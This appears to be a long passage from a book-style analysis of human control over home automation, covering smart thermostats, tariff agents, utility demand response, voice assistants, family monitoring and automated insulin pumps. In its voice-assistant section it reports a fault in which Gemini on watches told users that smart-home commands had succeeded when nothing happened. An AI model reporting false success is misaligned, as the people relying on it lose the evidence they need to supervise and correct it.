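Another way to deal with ambiguous data is to show people the conclusion before acting on it. In *How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?*, Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues studied a system called ThermoCoach in American homes in the summer of 2014. ThermoCoach used Bluetooth tags and motion sensors to estimate when each home was usually empty. It then emailed the household its current schedule and three alternatives, with promised savings of 5, 7 and 10 percent and a description of how much each might reduce comfort. The household could start a schedule with one click, edit it first or ignore the email.

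The 12-week trial compared three groups with Nest thermostats. One group programmed them by hand, one used the automatic learning, and one programmed them by hand and received the ThermoCoach email. The ThermoCoach group saved 4.7 percent more energy than the manual group and 12.4 percent more than the automatic group. Automatic learning therefore saved less energy than programming by hand. A thermostat that copies people's adjustments will copy their wasteful ones too, and people mostly adjust the temperature when they are uncomfortable.

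Eight of the 13 homes that received suggestions adopted one. Six of those eight had previously kept the same temperature whether or not anyone was home. As with the rules in the Essex flat, one approval covered many later actions. The trial does not show that approval alone produced the savings, because ThermoCoach had extra sensors and was designed to reduce waste, whereas the Nest learned from people's adjustments. The households were also highly educated.

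Nest's current thermostat offers both arrangements. According to Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*, owners can let the thermostat change the schedule and notify them, have it suggest changes for them to accept or reject, or turn the feature off. They can also erase what it has learned, which would help the couple whose guests had left, though they would lose the useful parts too.

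### Tariff Agent and the blame for mistakes

Choosing an electricity tariff differs from setting a thermostat because a mistake costs money but doesn't make the home cold. In *Tariff agent*, Alan, Costanza and colleagues (2016) tested software that measured a home's electricity use and picked the cheapest tariff for the next day. The tariffs were simulated but the electricity use was real, and participants kept whatever was left of a budget of £30 in the first trial or £80 in the second.

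Participants could choose between three levels of autonomy and change levels at any time. With suggestion only, where everyone started, the agent texted the person and switched tariffs if they replied "Yes". With semi-autonomy, it switched and sent a message afterwards. With full autonomy, it switched without announcing the change.

| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 12 |
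| Length in days | 14 | 42 |
| People who moved to semi-autonomy | 5 | 4 |
| People who chose full autonomy | 0 | 0 |
| Suggestions sent by text message | 15 | 139 |
| Percentage accepted by text message | 66 | 38 |

Part of the drop in acceptance comes from how acceptances were counted rather than from a loss of confidence. In the second trial, people accepted the agent's choice on the website another 49 times, early enough in the day that no message went out. Including those occasions, they accepted about 54 percent of its proposals.

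Nobody chose full autonomy, even though the agent sent regular reports on cost and tariff at every level. People who delegated the switching said they wanted to know when something changed. One busy participant said the confirmation messages made her feel in control. The messages were also useful because people could change the next day's tariff until nine in the evening. One woman read hers too late to change the tariff, so she put off her laundry to suit it.

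The agent used a crude forecast that assumed tomorrow's consumption would equal yesterday's. It picked the best tariff 65 percent of the time in the second trial. Participants could enter a better forecast if they expected guests or planned to do the washing, and 85 of the 110 forecasts they entered (77 percent) led to the right tariff. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because participants probably entered forecasts when they knew something unusual was coming. Still, the result suggests that people can provide useful information even when they leave the decision to the software.

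When the agent chose badly, participants mostly blamed themselves. One said the mistake was hers because she had not told the system her plans had changed. Another said, "I think it was always my fault." Alan and colleagues concluded that people who can adjust a system's autonomy feel in control and therefore responsible. They saw this as promising because people who share the blame may keep using an imperfect system.

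That conclusion goes further than the design allows, because every participant could adjust the autonomy and there was no comparison group without that option. Participants could also correct the forecast, which may explain the self-blame equally well. Self-blame also has a drawback. Several participants wrongly believed that the agent was learning their weekly habits. People who blame themselves for failing to predict their own laundry are unlikely to complain that the software ignores the day of the week, so the developer has less reason to improve it.

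### Newer controllers

These trials date from 2012 to 2015, and newer controllers have better forecasts and learning methods. *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* (Liang, Say and colleagues, 2025) presents a controller that uses reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trying actions and receiving rewards. The controller decides when to run the heating or cooling based on the weather, occupancy, wholesale electricity prices and recent overrides. In simulations, it cut costs significantly compared with simpler methods while maintaining or improving comfort.

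The controller records each override as 1 if the occupant turned the air conditioning on, −1 if the occupant turned it off, and 0 if nobody intervened. An override made because the visiting pregnant daughter was uncomfortable and one made because of a lasting change of taste would both be recorded as 1. Better learning cannot recover the reason from this record, although other data, such as a calendar entry for the visit, might supply it. A simulation cannot show how often residents would override the controller for reasons its designers had not thought of.

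Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes*, reviewed 541 studies from several disciplines and found four tensions: between automation and residents' agency, between what sensors measure and what residents experience, between personal settings and negotiation among people who share a home, and between efficiency and health. The tension between efficiency and health matters most when a party outside the home chooses the temperature.

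### When the utility changes the temperature

Demand response balances an electricity grid by changing consumption instead of supply. On a hot afternoon, when air conditioners push demand towards its peak, a utility may raise the temperature settings of participating homes by a few degrees or switch their cooling off for a fixed period. It may instead ask customers to use less. Pathak, Kang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* that occupants can override the change in either case but lose the incentive payment if they do.

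They cite a 2017 figure from the consultancy Navigant that up to 30 percent of households override the setting when the utility controls it directly. This figure counts households, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction the utility loses. A household that overrides in the last ten minutes of the control period has already contributed most of its reduction.

Discomfort is a leading reason for overrides, but Pathak and colleagues also cite research that found other motives, including personal autonomy and control over expenses and the timing of activities at home. They surveyed people in 20 homes in Massachusetts and Colorado, both at random times and just after someone had adjusted the thermostat. Of 220 answers that gave a reason for an action, 118 mentioned an immediate reaction to feeling too hot or too cold. Others mentioned the weather outside, routines or another person in the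 home, and only one mentioned money. These answers concern everyday actions such as opening windows and changing clothes, not specifically overrides of a utility's settings, but they suggest that a utility that models only comfort will mispredict much of what people do.

Each override may be reasonable. A resident with a fever or a sleeping baby has a good reason to cool the house, and so, arguably, does someone who simply dislikes having a company choose the bedroom temperature. A single override also has little effect on the grid. If 10,000 homes each reduce their demand by one kilowatt, the utility gains 10 megawatts, and one override removes a ten-thousandth of that, but 3,000 overrides would leave the utility with 7 megawatts.

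The utility could handle a steady override rate of 30 percent by enrolling about 14,300 homes to get its 10 megawatts. If households decided independently, the number of overrides among 10,000 homes would typically vary by only about √(10,000 × 0.3 × 0.7), or 46 homes, which is less than 0.05 megawatts. But hot weather affects every home at once, so households tend to override together. If 10 percent override on a warm day and 30 percent on the hottest day of the year, the utility loses another 2 megawatts on the day it most needs them.

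### How easy an override should be

Easy overrides protect people whose needs the utility cannot detect, including those for whom a hot or cold room is dangerous. They may also make people more willing to take part. A participant in *It is too Hot* was happy to let the thermostat take over "as long as it's very straightforward for me to override". That thermostat came from a university, and a utility would probably face more suspicion, since everyone in the first Tariff Agent trial said they distrusted energy companies. Nest Labs found in its early trials that people who fought a schedule they had not chosen used more energy than before. If a utility locks the thermostat to reduce demand one afternoon, the customer could refuse to take part the following summer.

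The argument for limits on overrides is that they affect people outside the home. According to Pathak and colleagues, a scheme that misses its target makes the grid less reliable, increases emissions from fossil fuels and can bring large penalties. Utilities that have to buy electricity at emergency prices during extreme weather can go bankrupt. Overrides also partly undo the sacrifice of neighbours who put up with the heat, and all the households in the scheme joined on the understanding that they would be paid for using less.

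These are good reasons for an override to cost the household money, as it already does through the lost payment, but weaker reasons to make the override hard to find or use. A confusing menu would deter people who struggle with the app, some of whom may be old or ill, but would hardly slow down a confident user who wants to be a little cooler.

Utilities could instead make overrides smaller and more predictable. If an event raises the setting by three degrees, the first press of the button could lower it by one. If savings are roughly proportional to the change in temperature, the utility would then lose 1 megawatt instead of 3 when 3,000 homes each pressed once. Anyone who needed more cooling could press again to restore the original setting. The utility could also let households opt out on the morning of an event. It would still lose a kilowatt from each household that did, but it would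 have several hours to replace it.

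## Voice assistants in homes with several people

A voice assistant may control every light, lock and blind in the house for anyone within earshot. Google and Amazon have moved from assistants that matched set phrases to ones built on language models, Gemini for Home and Alexa+. A language model can work out an action from a sentence that names neither the action nor the device. Google gives the example "The sun is too bright in the living room", which closes the blinds.

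### From a sentence to a command

When somebody says that sentence after the wake phrase "Hey Google", software turns the recording into text. The language model then compares the text with the rooms and devices in the home and chooses a device, a command and a setting. The assistant sends the command to the blind manufacturer's server, which passes it to the motor and returns a reply. The assistant then turns the reply into a spoken answer.

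Google's *Secondary User Verification*, a guide for device makers that still refers to the older Google Assistant, gives examples of these messages. A request to turn on a light contains the light's ID, the name of the command and the setting "on". The maker's server can report success, report an error or require a further check, in which case the assistant asks the user a question and resends the command with the answer attached. The maker can also vary the check with the situation, for instance by requiring a code to open a door only when the owner's key fob isn't nearby. The check therefore doesn't depend on the language model, so it can stop a mistaken action by the model.

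Where there is no check, a person can only interrupt the action or reverse it. Blinds may take twenty seconds to close, which leaves time to shout "stop", but a light changes at once. The person has no veto in either case, because the assistant doesn't announce the action and wait. In April, Google cut the response time for lights and plugs by up to 1.5 seconds, which also leaves users less time to cancel (Google, 2026).

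In May, Google let people combine more kinds of actions in one command, such as lowering the blinds, dimming the lights, setting a timer and starting a podcast. If the assistant gets each action right 97 percent of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all four right about 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴). About one in nine of these commands would contain a mistake, and the person who gave it would have to notice which action went wrong.

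The assistant also has to recognise whether anyone has given it an instruction. A feature called Continued Conversation keeps the microphone on for a few seconds after each answer so that people can follow up without the wake phrase, but the assistant may then hear talk meant for someone else. In *Gemini on your Google Home talking to itself?*, Keverenge (September 2026) reported that some speakers in conversational mode were picking up their own voice. Some users got duplicate timers because the assistant had treated its own confirmation as a new request.

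### Which actions need a code

Google will not certify a device for its system unless the maker follows the rules about checks for voice commands in Google's guide.

| Action | Required check |
|---|---|
| Switching a light on or off | None |
| Changing the heating or cooling | None, except a yes-or-no question for air conditioners in Japan |
| Locking a door or arming an alarm | None, though the maker may add a question |
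| Unlocking a door or disarming an alarm | Code |
| Opening a door, garage, gate or window | Code |
| Switching a camera on or off | Code |

Alexa has a similar rule for locks. Amazon says unlocking by voice is off until the user enables it for that lock in the Alexa app. According to the lock maker eufy's *How to unlock the Smart Lock R10*, the user must also set a four-digit code, which Alexa asks for each time.

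Purchases are less protected. Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa* describes a four-digit code that the account holder can turn on. Account holders can also restrict orders to recognised voices, but according to Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*, this restriction does not apply to digital purchases such as Kindle books and films. They can also turn off voice purchasing.

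Newer assistants can have less authority than the ones they replace. The Gemini phone app blocks any security action that needs a code and sends the user to the Google Home app. In August 2025, ElPell asked in the Google support forum thread *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN* why Gemini on a watch would not open a garage door. A Google specialist replied that Gemini blocks such actions and suggested switching the watch back to Google Assistant, which still allowed them. Google was also cautious about automations, which run without anyone speaking, and in January 2026 let them arm a security system but not disarm it.

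These rules mainly guard against intruders, and their approach is sensible because locking a door by mistake is usually less dangerous than unlocking it. They protect the people inside less well. A misheard command can turn off the heating in a frail person's bedroom without a code, although this could do more harm than switching off a camera.

A spoken code also proves only that the speaker knows four digits, which everyone in the room may know after hearing them once. Wyze, another lock maker, tells its customers that anyone speaking to a Google Home device can unlock the door with the code. When Alexa gained control of alarm systems, Engadget's *Alexa can control your home security system* (2018) reported that users could set a separate voice code to avoid shouting their usual one. This keeps the keypad code private, but people can overhear the voice code just as easily.

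Yes-or-no questions are instead meant to catch misunderstandings. They work best when they tell the user something new. In one of Google's examples, a user asks to switch the air conditioner to heating, and the assistant asks whether to set the heat to 28 degrees, a figure the user never gave. In Google's *Smart Home Security System Guide*, the assistant answers a request to arm the alarm by pointing out that the front door is open. Asking "Are you sure?" after a request to dim the living room light tells the user nothing new, and a household that hears such questions every evening will soon say yes without listening.

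### When the assistant wrongly reports success

In early September 2026, dozens of people with Pixel, Galaxy and OnePlus watches reported that Gemini on their watches had stopped controlling their smart homes. According to McNeal (2026), in *Wear OS users can't get Gemini to control their smart home*, the assistant told them it had carried out their commands when nothing had happened. The first person to post had the problem with lights, air conditioning, a vacuum cleaner and other devices. Gemini still worked on phones and speakers, and the Google Home app still worked on the watch.

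Someone standing under the lamp would notice the fault immediately, but someone on a train who told the watch to turn off a heater would not, and would have less reason to check than if the watch had stayed silent. People need evidence of what a system has done in order to supervise it, and here the only evidence came from the system itself.

A confirmation is useful only to the extent that the assistant would have said something else if the action had failed. Suppose one command in fifty fails. If the assistant says "done" every time, a person who hears it should still expect one failure in fifty. If the assistant correctly reported nine out of ten failures, the chance that a command had failed despite a "done" would drop to 0.002 ÷ 0.982, or about one in 490.

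Google's and Amazon's systems let a lock report its status to the assistant. In Google's example, the lock reports whether it is unlocked and whether it has jammed. For locks that take more than five seconds to finish, Amazon tells makers to send one message at the start and another at the end. These messages help only if the assistant waits for them and bases its answer on them. Google has not publicly explained which step failed on the watches.

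By 18 September, Google had said that it had fixed the fault. That day, *Gemini's rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto* (Horne, 2026) reported a different problem for some drivers. Gemini rejected commands that had worked for months, and replied to one driver that it could not control smart home devices while he was driving. This was annoying but safer than the earlier fault, because the driver knew that the air conditioning was still off and could use another method. Google continued to issue repairs, and *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers* (Keverenge, 2026) described more reliability improvements in November.

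Better reliability would reduce failures, but users would still need another way to detect the rest. A temperature sensor separate from the heater can show whether the room is cooling. A contact sensor can show that a door is open even when its lock reports that the bolt is out. For restaurant bookings and similar services, Amazon's *How Third-Party Services Work with Alexa+* says that the service provider emails a confirmation, which is better evidence than the assistant's own report. But the email goes to the address on the Amazon account, so a grandmother who books a taxi on her grandson's account may never see it.

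Google tells users of the Gemini phone app not to rely on it for requests that could cause injury if a device failed to start or stop. This is good advice, but users have to work out which requests those are. Turning off a fan heater in an empty kitchen is a convenience, for example, but it becomes a safety measure if the heater is beside a bed.

### The person who installs the system

The confirmation rules treat "the user" as one person. Geeng and Roesner (2019), in *Who's In Control?*, studied smart homes shared by several people. They interviewed 18 people and sent them short questions during their daily lives. The person who installed the devices had an outsized role in choosing, controlling and repairing them. Others in the home could use the devices but depended on the installer to fix them or change their setup. Parents and children also negotiated over what the children could do.

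Participants said little about privacy from others in their household. Geeng and Roesner warned that this might reflect their sample, which consisted mainly of the people who had brought the devices home. Someone who installed cameras, for example, is not a reliable source on how their partner feels about them.

The obvious technical remedy is to give each person separate permissions. Zeng and Roesner (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, gave seven households an app that could restrict control by person or location and notify people of one another's actions. Over a month, the households made little use of the restrictions, largely because their members trusted one another. Since all seven households had volunteered for the study together, this is weak evidence about homes where one person fears another, or where a member wouldn't dare to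 ask for a restriction.

Both studies predate assistants built on language models. These newer assistants should make everyday control more equal, since a person no longer needs to know that the installer named the lamp "Table Glow". Control over the settings remains unequal. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, switching to Gemini changes the assistant for everyone in the home at once, and the home can't switch back. A teenager or a lodger who can turn off a light by voice may therefore have had no say in the choice of assistant. The phone app also has a feature for controlling the home and asking about its history, but only administrators aged 18 or over can use more than its quick search, according to Google's *Learn more about Ask Home*.

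### An older resident, her daughter and a motion sensor

Suppose an 82-year-old woman lives alone with motion sensors in her hallway, bathroom and kitchen. Her daughter bought them, manages the account and visits twice a week. Over three weeks, the mother's nightly trips to the bathroom rise from one to three, and she starts reaching the kitchen an hour later in the morning. The software reports a possible decline in her health.

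It may be right, but the mother may also have started a new medicine or begun watching late films. As with the fall detector, most alerts may be false because the event is rare. If a decline occurs in 5 percent of months, and the software detects 80 percent of declines but raises an alert in 10 percent of ordinary months, only about 30 percent of its alerts will be correct. The mother can often explain the change in a sentence, which is a practical reason to ask her first, apart from any right she has to know.

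A system set up in the usual way would do the opposite and notify the daughter, because she holds the account. This is a concern given what Berridge and Wetle (2020) found when they questioned older mothers and their adult children for *Why Older Adults and Their Children Disagree About In-Home Surveillance Technology, Sensors, and Tracking*. The children liked the monitoring technologies more than their mothers did. They also tended to underestimate how well their mothers could understand the technology and how much it mattered to include them in the decision.

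Four rules for settling disagreements give different answers in this case.

| Rule | Who is told | Who may refuse | Who may change the settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner decides | Whoever the daughter chooses | The daughter | The daughter |
| The most cautious choice wins | Unclear | Unclear | Anyone, but only towards more caution |
| The person affected decides | The mother, then anyone she names | The mother | The mother, or someone acting on her instructions |
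| They negotiate | Whoever they agree on | Either of them, until they agree | Both together |

The owner's rule is quick and always produces an answer, which is probably why products use it. But the daughter owns the sensors while the mother may own the house, and nothing in the rule justifies giving the person who bought a sensor authority over information about another person's nights. The rule works better for repairs and software updates than for decisions about who gets what information.

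The cautious rule works when all the serious risks are on one side. If one person wants the front door locked overnight and another doesn't care, the door should be locked. In the mother's case there are risks on both sides. Telling the daughter guards against an untreated illness, but it risks the mother's privacy and may lead to pressure on her to move into a care home. Nobody can apply the rule without first deciding which danger matters more, which was the original disagreement.

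Letting the affected person decide fits this case best, since the information is about the mother's body and she bears most of the consequences. The daughter is affected too, because she will provide the care and feel responsible if something goes wrong. That entitles her to ask for information and to say what help she can offer without it, but not to collect it secretly.

A harder objection is that the decline might affect the mother's judgement. The sensor can't show whether it has, because it measures movement, and on the figures above most of its alerts are false. An alert therefore shouldn't transfer the decision to her daughter. Transferring it would require a proper assessment of whether the mother can still make it.

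The family can prepare for that possibility by negotiating an arrangement while the mother's judgement is not in doubt. She might agree that the system tells her first about a gradual change, and tells her daughter if she hasn't responded within two days. If there is no movement by noon, the wait might be an hour. She could then veto an alert to her daughter, within a time limit that fits the urgency. She could also set a date to review the arrangement, so that a decision she made at 82 isn't still in force at 90 without anyone having reconsidered it.

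Negotiation alone has a weakness, because the mother and daughter are not equally free to refuse. A mother who depends on her daughter for shopping may accept a sensor she hates. When they can't agree, the default should therefore be that the sensor stays off or its data stay with the mother. She should also have a pause button that works without the daughter's phone. The sensor needs a light that shows whether the pause has worked, because a spoken "monitoring is off" would not be enough after the fault of September 2026.

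### Visitors

A visitor usually can't see the settings. Google suggests asking Gemini "When did the nanny come home?" and says the assistant may search the camera history for a face that the household has labelled with the nanny's name. Since May 2026, a household can also have a recognised person's arrival trigger other devices. The parents decide what the system looks for in the data it collects from the nanny.

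Visitors can meaningfully consent to sensors in a home only if they know about them before they enter and can refuse without a serious penalty. A dinner guest can ask the host to turn off a camera, or can leave, but a nanny or paid carer who refuses may lose the job. An employer who wants real consent would have to mention the cameras before the carer accepts the position and offer a workable alternative, such as keeping cameras out of the rooms where the carer eats and rests.

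The security rules make it harder for guests to refuse being filmed. Google requires a code to switch a camera off by voice, so a guest who is uncomfortable in the living room needs the household's help to do it. The code is justified because it keeps burglars from switching the camera off, so the remedy is a physical lens shutter that a guest can close and everyone in the room can see.

Visitors can also get information about their hosts. Household managers can restrict voice searches of the camera history to people whose voices the system recognises, or open them to others, including guests and children. If guests can search, a plumber could ask the speaker what happened in the house that day. Google also warns that other people who speak to a shared device may be able to use its owner's linked music and video services.

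Visitors also affect what the software infers in the older woman's home. Motion sensors don't identify who moved, so a grandson who stays for a week and goes to the bathroom at night could make her appear ill. A guest setting that stopped recording during his visit would protect his privacy and keep his movements out of her health record. But the sensors also couldn't detect a real change in her health that week, so she and her daughter would need to agree on who checks on her. The grandson could ask her each morning how she slept.

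## Insulin pumps that dose automatically

Automated insulin delivery links a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and control software, so insulin delivery can change every few minutes without anyone deciding the dose. Mistakes are more dangerous than with a smart thermostat because a wrong dose of insulin can kill. A pump that adjusts every ten minutes does so 144 times a day, which is too often for the wearer to approve each dose. Wearers instead choose a glucose target, deal with faults and, on most systems, tell the software when they are about to eat. Some newer systems work without being told about meals, but they still depend on the wearer in other ways.

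### Diabetes and the equipment

Insulin is a hormone that lets the body's cells take up glucose from the blood. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, so the person must take it for life. Too little insulin raises blood glucose, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over the years. Several hours with almost no insulin can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids called ketones. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which can cause shaking, confusion and eventually unconsciousness.

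In type 2 diabetes, the body usually still makes some insulin but responds to it poorly. Many people with type 2 never take insulin, and those who do often still have some of their own if a dose is late. A system that works well in type 2 may therefore fail in type 1.

The sensor is a fine filament under the skin that estimates glucose every few minutes. The pump pushes fast-acting insulin under the skin through a small tube. It can deliver a slow trickle, called basal insulin, or a larger single dose, called a bolus. The control algorithm sets the amount and runs on the pump or on a phone. Royston, Hovorka and Boughton (2025), in *Closed-loop therapy*, reviewed six approved systems, whose algorithms adjust the insulin every five to ten minutes.

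Suppose the sensor reads 160 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and the target is 104, the default in CamAPS FX, a phone app from CamDiab. One unit of insulin lowers this wearer's glucose by 50, and 0.6 of a unit is still active from earlier doses. That insulin will lower glucose by 30 of the 56 needed, so the wearer needs only another 26 ÷ 50 = 0.52 units. An algorithm that ignored the earlier insulin would deliver 1.12 units and send glucose down to 74, and a brisk walk could then make it dangerously low. A cautious algorithm delivers part of the 0.52 units, waits for the next reading and calculates again.

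Real algorithms use more elaborate models. The one in the Omnipod 5 pump predicts glucose for the next hour, and CamAPS FX adapts to its user's total daily dose and to patterns at different times and meals. With any of them, the pump can add insulin or stop adding it but can't remove what it has already delivered, so the user has to eat if glucose falls too far.

### Why meals are hard

Food can raise glucose within minutes, while insulin from a pump may need an hour or more to reach its full effect. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* calls this delay the main barrier to a system that needs no input. If a person announces a meal and takes a bolus before eating, the insulin starts working earlier. Without the announcement, the software can respond only after glucose has begun to rise.

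*On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 69 studies of algorithms that handle unannounced meals. Detection typically took 25 to 40 minutes. The median algorithm caught 88 percent of meals, and 93 percent of its detections were correct. For someone who eats three meals a day, that means one missed meal about every three days and one false detection about every five. These medians come from different studies, many of them simulations, so they don't describe any one product. But they show why designers hesitate to give a full meal dose based on a detection, since insulin for a meal that nobody ate can cause low blood sugar.

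The system could ask "Have you just eaten?" before dosing. A correct answer would prevent some false detections, but it would come too late to recover the lost half hour. Telling the system before a meal is therefore more useful than giving approval after the software has detected it.

### What the person still does

A hybrid closed loop automates insulin between meals but relies on the user to announce each meal. A fully closed loop works without meal announcements. Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026), in *Fully closed-loop systems*, note that people disagree about the term "fully closed loop" and some reserve it for a system that needs no user input at all. They describe what the user still has to do roughly as follows.

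| Job | Hybrid closed loop | Fully closed loop | System with no announcements of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals | User announces them | Software responds | Software responds |
| Exercise and illness | User plans and adjusts | User plans and adjusts | Software responds |
| Failed sensor, pump or tube | User fixes it | User fixes it | User fixes it |

A framework published in October 2026 adds performance requirements for fully closed loops. Isaacs (2026) explains in *Diabetes Dialogue* that these systems must work without compulsory announcements of meals or activity and keep glucose between 70 and 140 mg/dL more than half the time. Trials must also show meaningful improvements in distress and quality of life among people who start with poor scores.

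Most trials use a wider band, measuring time in range as the percentage of time that glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL. One percentage point is about 14 minutes a day. Isaacs equates the framework's minimum with roughly 70 percent time in range. Time in range doesn't show whether glucose was too high or too low the rest of the time, so trials usually report time below 54 mg/dL separately.

### How the human contribution fades

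Announcing meals for years is tedious. *The CRUMB study* attributes missed boluses to forgetfulness, burnout, mental overload and the stigma of dosing insulin around other people. Up to 50 percent of adolescents skip or delay boluses for meals or snacks, according to a figure cited by Royston, Hovorka and Boughton.

The CLOuD trial followed young people on a hybrid system for 48 months from diagnosis. In *Insulin Bolus Patterns in Newly Diagnosed Youth With Type 1 Diabetes*, Royston, Ware and colleagues (2026) analysed 48 of them, aged 10 to 16 when they joined. The median number of meal-related boluses fell from 5.5 to 3.7 a day, and their share of all insulin fell from 58 to 34 percent. The carbohydrate that users entered fell by about 22 percent, and time in range fell from 81 to 65 percent.

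The number of boluses and their share of insulin fell at different times. For the first two years, the number stayed between 5.0 and 5.9 a day, while the share dropped to 40 percent. The number fell mainly in the last two years, when the share dropped only another six points. Forgetting to announce meals therefore can't explain most of the fall in the share.

Growing need for insulin explains much of it. After diagnosis, the body's remaining insulin production fades, and puberty then makes insulin less effective. Dividing the average meal dose by its share of all insulin gives a total of about 26 units a day at the start and 65 at the end. The young people's meal boluses grew from 15 units to 22, but the algorithm supplied most of the increase, with its delivery growing from roughly 11 units to 39.

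Some of that extra insulin should probably have come from meal boluses. The system calculates these from an insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio that somebody has to enter and update. Royston and colleagues found that the amount of insulin per 10 grams of carbohydrate doubled over the four years, but the rise in glucose after meals still grew from 49 to 59 mg/dL. They concluded that users were missing some boluses and that the boluses they did take were too small, because the ratios were outdated or users underestimated their food. An outdated ratio poses the same problem as the instructions that Dimitrios never revised for his Digital Me.

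The study had no food diaries, so it can't show whether a missing announcement meant that the user forgot or that there was no snack to announce. It also can't show how much of the lost time in range came from weaker input and how much from adolescence. It does show that the algorithm partly compensates for missed announcements, but only after glucose has risen. A family that sees only a tolerable average may not notice that announcements have become less frequent.

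### Trials in type 1 diabetes

A fully closed loop can look excellent or slightly disappointing depending on what researchers compare it with. In the CLOSE-IT trial, both groups used the same open-source software (Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026, *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement*). Bellini (2026, *Diabetes Dialogue*) describes a study in which the same adults used MiniMed's new Vivera algorithm with and without meal announcements. The CLEAR trial in adolescents compared a fully closed loop with ordinary pumps (Kadiyala, Allen and colleagues, 2025, *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents*). *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* (Kitsios and Trakatelli, 2026) reviews two Cambridge trials that compared a fully closed loop with conventional insulin treatment.

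| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Time in range, fully closed loop (%) | Time in range, comparison (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSE-IT, type 1 | 73 adults | Same system, meals announced | 66 | 69 |
| Vivera, type 1 | 24 adults | Same system, meals announced | 74 | 82 |
| CLEAR, type 1 | 24 adolescents | Usual pump with a sensor, no automation | 45 | 32 |
| Cambridge dialysis trial, type 2 | 26 adults | Conventional insulin, sensor readings hidden | 53 | 38 |
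| Second Cambridge trial, type 2 | 28 adults | Conventional insulin, sensor readings hidden | 66 | 32 |

CLOSE-IT gives the most direct evidence on announcing meals. All participants first used the system for 12 weeks while announcing meals. The researchers then randomly assigned 36 people to stop announcing and 37 to continue for another 12 weeks. After adjustment for the first phase, those who stopped spent 2.2 percentage points less time in range than those who continued, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6.2 points less to 1.7 points more. The true average effect could plausibly range from a loss of an hour and a half a day to a gain of 25 minutes. Lal and colleagues describe the safety results as encouraging, but caution that the trial excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets and that this open-source software needs careful individual tuning before it works well without announcements.

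The loss was larger in the Vivera study, at 8.5 points, or about two hours a day. Its participants had managed their diabetes unusually well beforehand, with about 83 percent time in range. The CLOSE-IT participants reached only about 70 percent, even when announcing every meal. People who announce accurately have more to lose by stopping, which may explain part of the difference, although the algorithms also differed. Time below 54 mg/dL stayed at 0.2 to 0.3 percent with and without announcements, and the study recorded no serious device-related adverse events.

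FCL@Home compared a fully closed loop with participants' usual system, which was a hybrid system for some and an unautomated pump and sensor for others. The trial's registry entry, *Fully Closed Loop at Home (FCL@Home)* (2023), lists a planned enrollment of 36 people aged 14 to 60, half of them with high average glucose. Participants spent five days under supervision and a week at home. Type 1 BETTER's *Can insulin delivery be fully automated?* reports an average gain of 6 points in time in range, mostly from fewer highs at night, and about 13 points for those who started with the highest average glucose. The mixed comparison group makes it hard to tell how much of this gain came from dropping announcements and how much from giving some people automation for the first time.

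In 82 supervised exercise sessions during the same trial, participants had 16 lows that interrupted the workout and required sugar, or about one for every five sessions. None fell below 54 mg/dL. Some participants also reported less control and flexibility and a lower quality of life, so a reduced workload was not an improvement for everyone.

### What adolescents made of it

CLEAR recruited 24 people aged 13 to 19 whose average glucose was above the recommended level. Each spent eight weeks on the fully closed loop and eight on their usual pump with a sensor, in random order. Time in range was 13 points higher on the closed loop, or about three hours a day, but at 45 percent it was still far below the usual goal of 70. In an earlier camp study that Lal and colleagues describe, 16 adolescents on an open-source system spent about 80 percent of their time in range even without announcing meals.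 However, they used each version for only three days, under supervision, whereas the CLEAR participants were chosen because they were struggling at home.

All twelve CLEAR participants who gave interviews said managing their diabetes took less effort. One 20-year-old said, "I'm not really diabetic at the moment." Several enjoyed eating without having to do calculations or take out a phone in front of friends. Some ate more unhealthy food as a result, while others became more careful because the algorithm was slow to bring down high blood sugar. On questionnaires, scores for diabetes distress and fear of low blood sugar improved slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount, and the trial was small enough to have missed a modest effect.

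The app had two optional controls. "Boost" made the algorithm deliver more insulin for a limited time, and "Ease Off" made it deliver less. The researchers told participants not to use them routinely. Interviewees said they typically used Boost two or three times a week, for half an hour to an hour, often after sugary food or when glucose had stayed high. They used Ease Off mainly to avoid low glucose during physical activity.

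These buttons are interventions in Schmidt and Herrmann's sense, and they save the user from working out a dose. But someone who presses Boost after every pizza is in effect announcing the meal late. Designers should count these presses before concluding that a system has eliminated mealtime work.

### Trials in type 2 diabetes

In the first Cambridge trial, people on kidney dialysis used each treatment for 20 days. One participant had a severe episode of low blood sugar during the closed-loop period, but the algorithm was not running at the time. In the second trial, each treatment lasted eight weeks. Nobody had a severe low, but one person developed an abscess where the insulin tube entered the skin. Participants worried more about lows on the closed loop than on conventional treatment, even though they spent no more time with low blood sugar.

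The gain in the second trial, from 32 to 66 percent, came from the combination of a pump, closed-loop dosing and visible glucose readings. The comparison group used conventional insulin and wore a sensor whose readings they could not see, so some of the benefit may have come from the visible readings alone. The trial supports offering the combination to similar patients, but it doesn't show that a fully closed loop works better than a hybrid one.

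*Efficacy and Safety of Automated Insulin Delivery*, a meta-analysis of trials in type 2 diabetes, found that fully closed loops raised time in range by 23 percentage points and hybrid loops by 13. This doesn't show that fully closed loops work better, because the two averages come from different trials with different patients and settings, and patients who start close to the goal have less room to improve. Only a trial that assigns similar people to each type of loop could settle which works better.

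### The position in 2026

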